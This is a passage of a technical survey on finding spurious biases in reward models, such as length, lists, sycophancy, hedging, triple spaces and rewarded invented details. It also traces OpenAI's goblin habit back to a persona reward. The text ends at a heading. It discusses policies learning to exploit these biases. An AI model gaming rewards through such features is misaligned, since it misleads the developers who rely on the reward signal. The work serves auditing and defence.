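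$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbf 1[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\big|$$

The skew rate is how often the reward model prefers the version with the feature. The miscalibration rate is how often its choice differs from the annotators' majority choice. The table gives ten invented pairs in which the feature is a numbered list and the alternative is prose.

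| Pair | Prompt | Score gap (list minus prose) | Reward model prefers | Most people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How-to | +0.8 | List | List |
| 2 | How-to | +0.1 | List | List |
| 3 | How-to | −0.2 | Prose | List |
| 4 | How-to | +0.2 | List | List |
| 5 | How-to | −0.1 | Prose | Prose |
| 6 | Explanation | +0.3 | List | Prose |
| 7 | Explanation | −0.4 | Prose | Prose |
| 8 | Explanation | +0.5 | List | Prose |
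| 9 | Explanation | +0.6 | List | Prose |
| 10 | Explanation | +0.9 | List | Prose |

The reward model scores the list higher in seven of the ten pairs, so its skew rate is 70%. The majority of people prefer the list in four, so the human skew rate is 40%. The reward model's ranking differs from the majority's on pairs 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, so the miscalibration rate is 50%.

The human skew rate is a better target than 50%, because people may have good reasons to prefer the feature. Matching it isn't sufficient, though, because a reward model could also prefer the list in exactly four pairs but choose the wrong four. Miscalibration is at least the gap between the two skew rates, here 30 points, and it is larger whenever some disagreements go in opposite directions.

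Splitting the pairs by prompt type changes the diagnosis. The miscalibration rate is 80% on explanations but only 20% on how-to questions, where the reward model favours lists slightly less often than people do. Discouraging lists everywhere would therefore make the how-to scores worse.

Five pairs per prompt type are enough for an illustration but not for an audit. Each type needs at least 100 pairs, which gives a measured rate of 40% a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points.

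### Five features compared with human judgement

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied these measures to length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used about 100 queries on which it could plausibly matter. The sycophancy queries, for example, expressed an opinion, and the vagueness queries asked about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and a version of RATE produced the pairs. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

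The average miscalibration rate across four reward models was 39.4%. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, so on those features the models matched the human majority no more often than random guessing would. The rate was only about 15% for list structure because the annotators shared the models' strong preference for lists.

The sycophancy results show why the skew rate isn't enough. The reward models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but their miscalibration rate was roughly 40%, so they often disagreed with people on individual pairs. The problem was more obvious in LLM judges, which preferred the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

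The researchers also measured how strongly each feature predicted which answer in a pair was preferred. They turned each feature into a number, such as a token count for length, and correlated the difference between the two answers with the preference. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign matters more, because it means that on average the reward models tended to prefer answers with more of these features, while people slightly tended to prefer answers with less of them.

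All four reward models were trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that dataset, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. People favoured jargon less in the counterfactual pairs than in the training sample, possibly because technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, whereas the rewritten answers added only the terms.

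The 39.4% figure includes some noise. If annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, and made independent errors, even a perfect reward model would differ from a majority of three on about 7% of pairs. Annotators could also declare a tie, and the formula counts anything other than a majority for the feature as a preference against it. If they declared a tie, a reward model that scored the biased version even slightly higher would count as miscalibrated. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain rates above 50%.

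Another weakness is that every pair began with a plain answer, so the version without the feature went through the rewriter twice and the version with it only once. The annotators read the same texts that the models scored, so their disagreements with the models are real, but the named feature may not be the only cause.

### Newer reward models can penalise verbosity

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa network.

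A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words on average) for each problem. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions much more verbosely, averaging 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the verbose version.

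The table shows how often each reward model did so. The hedging column gives the average drop in accuracy across four benchmarks when the correct answer begins with an expression of doubt. The last column gives the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers many kinds of prompt.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong | Loss from hedging (points) | Length–reward correlation |
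|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 0.27 |

The DeBERTa model has the usual bias towards longer text. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% score probably reflects a preference for the longer solution, which is always the correct one in this test. The four newer models are biased against verbosity. AllenAI's model preferred the wrong solution in 44% of comparisons with a verbose correct one, but in only 19% with a concise one. The newer models' developers curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect.

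The rewriting may account for part of the drop. Only the verbose solutions are rewrites, so any clumsy wording or new mistakes from the small rewriter would lower their scores too. Adding a verbose version of each wrong solution would help separate the effect of length from the effect of rewriting.

The last column shows that a correlation between length and reward can mislead. The correlation is positive on RewardBench 2 for all four newer models, although they penalise verbosity in the controlled test. Longer answers in RewardBench 2 may be better, or may belong to prompts whose answers score higher in general. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, the absolute correlation within a prompt averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

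These results also make it harder to explain why chat answers doubled in length under GRPO in Li and colleagues' training runs. Their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalises verbose mathematics in these results. It may still favour length in chat, or the longer answers may have contained extra information that deserved a higher reward. Testing the model on counterfactual pairs built from chat prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

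### Hedging, answer position and familiar styles

For the hedging test, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and then direct wrong answers. But the models usually preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. On multiple-choice school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

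The newer reward models preferred the direct version of the correct answer more than 99% of the time even on mathematics questions they got wrong themselves, where penalising hedges seems harder to justify. A policy trained against such scores would probably learn to sound certain regardless of its actual confidence. The effect depends on the subject. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, AllenAI's model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

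The models also preferred answers because of their position in a list of options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. DeBERTa generally favoured the last option and the newer models the first. On mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 percentage points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it was at most 5.3 for the newer models. When the options were listed in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on school mathematics differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions, but on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, the two were equal.

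The fifth feature Fein and colleagues examined in detail was resemblance to a particular language model's writing. They calculated the probability each of ten language models assigned to an answer, relative to the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward. The absolute correlations averaged about 0.1, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models. This evidence is weaker than the length test because it has no counterfactual pairs. Answers that resemble one model's writing may also be better or worse, and the reward model may be responding to that difference in quality.

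### Bold text, lists and emojis

A policy may learn to exploit formatting because adding bold text is easier than improving an argument. For each of several formats, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) paired 200 answers that used the format with versions that had it removed. The table shows how often four scorers, all from 2024 or earlier, preferred the formatted version.

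| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, including length bias. The retrained model preferred bold text less than FsfairX did, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Reber and colleagues tested the same two models and found that OffsetBias had improved less on length than simple averages suggested, and that the retraining may have made it penalise complexity. An audit that covers only the feature a developer meant to fix would miss these side effects.

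Chatbot Arena voters also favoured bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did in comparable data. Unlike GPT-4, they didn't favour emojis or links.

A reward model can pick up a format preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every training example that contained the format being tested, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, and the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Even 0.14% raised the list preference to 71.5%. Checking a random sample of the training data could easily miss so few pairs, while a test on counterfactual pairs would show the preference clearly.

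Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, and the policies exploited that bias. PPO produced more of both formats than offline Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from a fixed set of ranked answers. The researchers attribute this to PPO's repeated sampling, which lets the policy keep finding and reinforcing whatever scores well.

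### What RM-Bench measures

Auditing a reward model takes some work, so developers often begin with a public benchmark. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh a factual error. In one example, a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19, to 4.66.

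The benchmark has prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Both answers come in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal comparisons the styles match, and in the Hard comparisons the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

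A reward model that ignores style should score about the same on all three. A large drop from Easy to Hard indicates a preference for elaborate answers, and a higher score on Hard indicates a preference for simpler ones. One model in the original tests, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2024, the model with the best overall accuracy scored 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report much better results after training on 26 million curated pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a Gemma 2 model on the older Skywork data (version 0.2) as the baseline for a debiasing method, and found that it still had the bias seen in earlier reward models.

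| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall in October 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with extra corrected pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

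The best of these models have largely solved the benchmark, but the small ones still score more than 30 points lower on Hard than on Easy. A good score doesn't rule out a bias on particular prompts. The two Qwen3 models favour elaborate answers on RM-Bench, yet both penalised verbose solutions in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. The tests aren't equivalent, since RM-Bench averages over four subjects and varies Markdown as well as length. Together they suggest a reward model can prefer elaborate text in one setting and penalise it in another, which a single overall score wouldn't show.

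The benchmark can somewhat predict how well a policy will perform. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined four policies trained with PPO against different reward models. Policies whose reward models scored higher on Hard chat comparisons lost less in an evaluation that corrects for style. Four policies is a small sample, and the benchmark's correlation with performance on other tasks was moderate and uncertain (0.55, p = 0.07). The correlation for RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, was lower, at 0.21.

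### When a preference for lists or length is legitimate

A preference for lists or length isn't always spurious. A numbered list, for example, helps someone follow a recipe. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, people largely shared the reward models' preference for lists, so training a reward model to ignore lists would have moved it away from human judgement.

Agreement with annotators isn't conclusive, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited most of their annotators online for studies meant to take three or four minutes, and a list is easy to skim in that time. Someone who has to rely on the answer might prefer the reasoning that connects the points. For factual questions, a safer test is to put an error in the longer or better-formatted version, as RM-Bench does. If the reward model still scores that version above the correct one, it gives too much weight to length or formatting, however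 much people like them.

The size of the preference matters even when its direction is right. In the Schrödinger's cat example, a reader might reasonably like the extra clause a little, but not 19 times as much as they like the answer being correct. Skew and miscalibration don't measure size, because they depend only on which version scores higher. An audit should also report the average change in score and compare it with the change from fixing a real mistake.

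Legitimate preferences also have limits, which comparing a single pair of answers can't reveal. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a format bias that people share can cause trouble in training. For example, people may prefer 300 tokens to 150 but dislike 1,200. A reward model tested only on the first comparison would look well calibrated, and training could then push answers far past the lengths tested. Testing several amounts of the feature, including more than any current answer contains, shows where human preference levels off and whether the reward keeps rising past that point.

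## Searching for features nobody suspected

An audit that starts from a suspected feature can only test what somebody has already thought of. Fein and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for several biases, but they had no reason to try putting three spaces between words, which often raises the score this reward model gives. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy discovered this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (February 2026), using a search in which language models propose the features to test.

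### How the search works

Wang and colleagues call a feature $A$ a bias if the reward model favours it and a trusted judge doesn't. For counterfactual pairs in which $y_1$ has the feature and $y_0$ lacks it, the two conditions are

$$R(A)=\mathbb E\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big]>0,\qquad J(A)=P(\text{judge prefers } y_1)<0.5$$

A tie counts as half a win. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, acts as the judge in place of human annotators. The search needs only the reward model's scores, not access to its weights.

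It runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or interpreting dreams, because the reward model's preferences can vary by topic. In a check on seven known formatting features, the reward model favoured only bold text across 512 varied prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists across 64 requests for how-to guides. The researchers wrote the topics, and language models turned each one into scenarios and then into prompts.

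For each topic, the search has six steps:

1. *Sample and score.* Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their answers.
2. *Propose features.* A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and lists features that distinguish them. The software reverses the scores first, so the instruction is to find what low-scoring answers have in common. This steers the proposals towards undesirable features that actually go with high rewards. The instructions don't mention reward-model bias, which might elicit a list of well-known biases.
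3. *Cluster.* A language model groups about 250 proposals by meaning and keeps one from each group, which leaves 64.
4. *Rewrite and measure.* GPT-5-mini adds each feature to existing answers, and the reward model scores the new versions. The search discards some of the candidates that raise the reward least. The judge, which accounts for most of the cost, then compares pairs only for the remaining candidates, and the search discards some of those it likes most.
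5. *Select.* The search keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate does better on one goal without doing worse on the other.
6. *Mutate.* A language model sees each survivor's past results and writes four variations. The old and new candidates go through steps 3 to 5 again.

After five rounds, ten candidates remain. Wang and colleagues validate them on new prompts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters alongside GPT-5-mini. A candidate has to pass a significance test for both the reward model and the judge. At the usual 5% threshold, ten independent tests of features with no effect would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time, so the researchers apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates. They also merge duplicates by hand and remove features that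 people wouldn't mind.

A final test on unseen prompts requires evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. It doubles the second-smallest of their p-values and multiplies the result by 17, the number of candidates that got this far. The corrected value must be below 0.01. If the three p-values are 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.4, the corrected value is 0.0034, so the feature passes even though one rewriter gave no real evidence of an effect.

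### From a typo to triple spaces

The 17 candidates came from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have searched for news of an event that never happened, and telling users that the assistant learns continuously.

The triple-space candidate came from questions about politics. A typo in one of the sampled answers led to a series of proposals about typography.

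| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that kept only features with a positive effect on reward would have dropped this line. The search probably kept them because their judge preference was so low. No candidate can have a judge preference below 0%, so doubled words are on or very near the Pareto frontier whatever their reward.

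None of the ordinary answers that Wang and colleagues checked contained triple spaces, so comparing high-scoring with low-scoring answers could not have directly revealed the reward model's bias towards them. When they tested the other topics, the reward model favoured triple spaces on most, but not all, conversational topics that call for plain text.

A policy is unlikely to exploit this bias, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the policy samples, and a normal policy almost never writes triple spaces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not learn to exploit every bias they find, but they consider it hard to predict which ones it will.

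### A reward for invented details

The search also found an edit that a policy could easily learn, which is to add a short quotation from a named official when answering questions about plausible but made-up events. In one pair, the original answer says it can't provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the rewritten answer adds a denial from an invented editor-in-chief.

The researchers suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own feature, which described answers that give specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2.52-point gap corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this may be one reason models trained on human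 feedback become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

The search's name for this feature was too narrow. A developer who discouraged only quotations from officials would leave the reward for other invented details in place. Reading the pairs behind each finding can help catch names that are too narrow.

### How much the search could miss

Wang and colleagues compared their search with a simpler best-of-$N$ method, which proposes all its candidates at the start and keeps the best. Each method tested 320 candidates per topic. The full search used five rounds with four variations per survivor, and an intermediate version used three rounds with eight. To avoid counting the same bias several times, the researchers scored each set of findings with

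$$\text{DABS}=\sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\Big)$$

where $e_i$ is a numerical representation of the meaning of feature $A_i$, scaled to length one, and the features run from the largest reward effect to the smallest. A feature that means nearly the same as an earlier one adds almost nothing. Five rounds did best overall, followed by three rounds and then best-of-$N$. The researchers ran each method only once, and only six topics produced findings to compare, so the ranking is tentative. It does fit the triple-space case, where the final feature emerged only after several mutations.

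They also tested whether the proposal step could find biases they had planted. They changed a reward model's scores for answers that began with a word like "Sure", used section headers or contained lists, and then added random noise. The language model could still propose the opening word when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. Across the three features, it succeeded more often when a feature appeared in a moderate share of the answers than when it was very rare or nearly universal.

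The researchers take these results as a sign that the search hasn't missed any obvious and widespread bias. But openers, headers and lists are among the first things a language model would suggest anyway. Its success under heavy noise may mean that the model was guessing from general knowledge, with little help from the rewards. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the proposals don't depend strictly on the scores. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the search can find unfamiliar biases. It also covered only the first proposals, not the later rounds, and each measurement used ten trials.

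### Training a model to explain the scores

The evolutionary search has to test every new candidate with fresh rewrites. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of such tests to train a language model to explain new pairs of answers directly. The explainer is given two answers, told which one the reward model scored higher, and names features that might account for the difference.

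The explainer first learns by imitating explanations from GPT-4o. It then proposes several features for each pair of answers, and a rewriter adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal succeeds if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Direct Preference Optimization then trains the explainer to favour the successful proposals.

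In one example, the prompt is to solve $2v-24+26=0$, whose solution is $v=-1$. An answer with numbered steps gives $v=24$ and scores 4.81, while one without steps gives $v=4$ and scores 2.39. The explainer identified the step-by-step explanation as a reason for the gap. Removing the steps lowered the first score by 3.59, and adding steps to the second answer raised its score by 1.31. Both answers are wrong, so the reward model was giving higher scores for the appearance of a derivation.

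He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Most explanations fail the test, so a developer should check each one before acting on it. The test also counts any change in the right direction as a success, however small.

From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues derived six suspicious preferences:

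- padding;
- polished or prestigious wording;
- repeating the user's own context;
- widening the scope of the answer;
- decisive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

These features are more familiar than triple spaces. The explainer describes differences between existing answers, and its training data included two collections of known reward hacks, so the search was not entirely free of prior suspicions. Precise statements of uncertainty can also be useful when accurate.

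### Generating answers that the reward model misjudges

Another approach looks for individual mistakes without naming a feature. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that generates answers the reward model scores too low or too high.

To find good answers with low scores, it starts with a policy trained to write preferred answers. At each position $i$, the software takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and chooses the token $v$ that minimises

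$$r(x,[y_{<i},v])-\alpha\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $\pi$ is the policy and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency matters. (The printed formula has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens and contradict the stated aim.) To find bad answers with high scores, the method uses a second policy, trained on reversed preferences, and picks tokens that raise the reward. An answer of 300 tokens requires 1,500 reward scores, nearly all of them for unfinished text, which reward models don't normally see.

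REFORM found more errors among good answers than random edits or prompts based on a fixed list of attributes did. It had no clear advantage among bad answers, where those simpler methods also worked, although bad answers with high scores matter more for reward hacking. REFORM found more of these high-scoring bad answers when it considered ten or more tokens at each position, but the text became less readable.

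The method finds examples but does not explain them, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. In one example, a user asks how to carry out a cyberattack. A generated refusal with misspellings and random capital letters scores −1.21, while a harmful answer scores 2.08. The refusal's low score may be due to the refusal itself, the spelling or the capitals, and only further tests on counterfactual pairs could separate these possible causes.

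### Scoring every possible one-token answer

A search can cover every possible answer when the answers are very short. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. With each of ten open reward models, they scored every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model.

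This showed that eight of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words, although a word's frequency in English should not affect its reward. The effect remained in five models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. They suspect that it carries over from the language models on which the reward models are built.

Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with rankings from a website where people choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked around 200th with human voters but around 6,600th on average with the reward models. The researchers suggest training against harmful content may have taught the models to avoid any mention of some groups. The website's users aren't a representative sample, but the gap is large enough to merit investigation.

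One-token answers can't reveal a preference for length, lists or invented evidence. Christian and colleagues extended the search to longer strings with an algorithm that uses the reward model's gradients and therefore needs its weights. Many of the high-scoring strings it found are ungrammatical, so a policy kept close to ordinary text might never produce them.

### Mining the preference data

A developer can also look for shortcuts before training a reward model. UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), uses a language model to propose surface patterns and write each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for more than three list items. Running the programs over the data shows which patterns occur more often with each label.

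A pattern must pass Fisher's exact test, which tests for association between two categorical variables, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among accepted patterns, while Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. The association must then hold in a separate part of the data.

On RewardBench 2 prompts that test whether an answer stays on topic, length and formatting were the main findings, and both were associated with rejected answers. On safety prompts, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, where 1 means no association with the label. Refusing a dangerous request can be right, so a strong association doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. On prompts with precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features survived.

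A pattern in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. In tests on text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 that neither of two trained models relied on. UNMASK can verify whether a model relies on a pattern by editing the text, but its RewardBench 2 analysis included no reward model. RewardBench 2 is an evaluation set, and a reward model can learn these patterns only if its own training data contains them.

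The five approaches need different access and return different kinds of evidence.

| Approach | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Reward scores, rewriters and a judge | Named features with measured effects |
| RewardExplainer | Reward scores, a rewriter and a trained explainer | Explanations of individual pairs, which can be grouped into features |
| REFORM | Scores for unfinished answers, and policies that write good and bad answers | Individual answers with misleading scores |
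| Scoring every token | A score for every token in the vocabulary | A complete ranking of one-token answers |
| UNMASK on preference data | Labelled answers, but no reward model | Programs that detect patterns associated with the label |

The evolutionary search gives the most directly usable result for a developer who can query a reward model but doesn't yet know what to fix. Mining the preference data first could give the search extra candidates.

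### Edits that change more than one thing

To save money, Wang and colleagues usually compare a rewritten answer with the original, so they lose RATE's protection against the rewriter's unintended changes. They instruct the rewriter to leave existing mistakes alone, and GPT-5-mini gave the vast majority of pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature. Using three rewriters helps unless they all make the same unintended change.

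In some of the published pairs, the original answer is a one-line refusal and the new version adds a sentence, such as advice to see a mental health professional. The reward model may give a higher score for that advice in particular, or for almost any addition to a bare refusal. Careful rewriting can't remove this ambiguity, but testing an unrelated sentence of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations. The triple-space result is less open to this objection because the words in its published pairs are identical.

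One of He and colleagues' examples has a similar flaw. The feature is answering directly before giving context, and the prompt asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring answer wrongly implies that cattle have wings. Its score rose by 2.73 when the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start, but this edit also added a correct statement to a muddled answer. The higher-scoring answer was already correct, and moving its direct reply to the end lowered the score by only 1.31.

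### A judge that shares the bias

The evolutionary search can find only features on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both favour flattery, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the search rejects the feature. This is a realistic risk because the LLM judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests preferred sycophantic answers much more often than people did.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and well aligned, and they publish example pairs to show that people would dislike the features found. Those pairs can reveal features that the judge wrongly rejected. They can't reveal features that it wrongly accepted, because the search discards every feature the judge accepts. A developer could look for these by showing people a sample of the features that raised the reward and that the judge accepted. A second judge from another company would also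 help, provided it doesn't have the same bias.

The 0.5 threshold also excludes reward model preferences that are in the right direction but far too strong. If the judge prefers slightly more detail in 55% of pairs and the reward model adds three points for it, this doesn't count as a bias, but a policy could still exploit it.

### Topics and features outside the search

The 13 topics without findings may still have biases that the search did not propose or that were too weak to pass its strict tests. Because the prompts are synthetic and the researchers chose the topics, a developer should repeat the search on prompts from the planned training run. Wang and colleagues studied only the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so other reward models need their own audits.

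Even on a suitable topic, the search is a poor way to find length bias, the most familiar kind of bias. Its instructions discourage features that require large changes, and the rewriter is told to keep the length about the same. These rules make the counterfactual pairs cleaner but keep the search from finding some important features, so an automated search should supplement tests for known biases, not replace them.

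Other features are hard to put into words. For example, the resemblance to a particular language model's writing that Fein and colleagues measured may consist of many small habits, each with little effect alone. A rewriter can't reliably add a style that nobody can describe, and UNMASK can only detect features that a simple program can compute.

Looking inside the reward model might reveal features that nobody has named in advance. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into many components, ideally with one meaning each. They had low expectations of finding spurious features across a large dataset this way, because their implementation had missed some of the features that affect reward. They were also unsure whether the method would work better than reading the answers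 that a reward model scores highly. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues had less success with such components than with their own search, though they still consider the approach worth pursuing.

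## Tracing a habit of the policy back to its reward

A reward model's preference for a feature may go unnoticed until training has made that feature common, so another kind of audit starts from the trained model. Someone notices an odd habit in its answers, then searches the training records for a reward that favoured it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search, which began because ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more and more often.

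### From a word count to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

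With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more frequent, and OpenAI found that they clustered under "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A trend picked up from the internet should have spread more evenly.

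OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the rollouts with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

### How the habit reached other prompts

That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. When OpenAI tracked mentions over training, the rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The rates themselves could still be far apart. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it would be fivefold in both cases.

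The habit probably spreads in part because the same network answers under every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. Reusing rollouts can also spread it. OpenAI describes a loop in which playful answers earn more reward, some of them contain the tic, and the model is then trained on those answers again in supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

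*The Persona Hierarchy Model* includes a controlled version of this problem. It fine-tunes small open models on answers that always mention a goblin, under various system prompts, including the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
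| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When models were trained only under a persona prompt, the habit appeared almost entirely under that prompt. When they had first been trained without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This suggests how OpenAI's two routes might have worked together. Once goblins were in the general fine-tuning data, a habit rewarded only under the Nerdy prompt could spread more easily to other prompts. The comparison is loose, though, because these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on examples that all contained the word, while OpenAI's reward only favoured it.

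The same paper's regularisation method, PPR, can keep such a habit from spreading. It adds a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original answers when there is no system prompt. For Qwen3-4B trained under a generic assistant prompt, PPR cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. PPR would not help a model that already had the habit, because the penalty would preserve the habit.

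### What OpenAI removed

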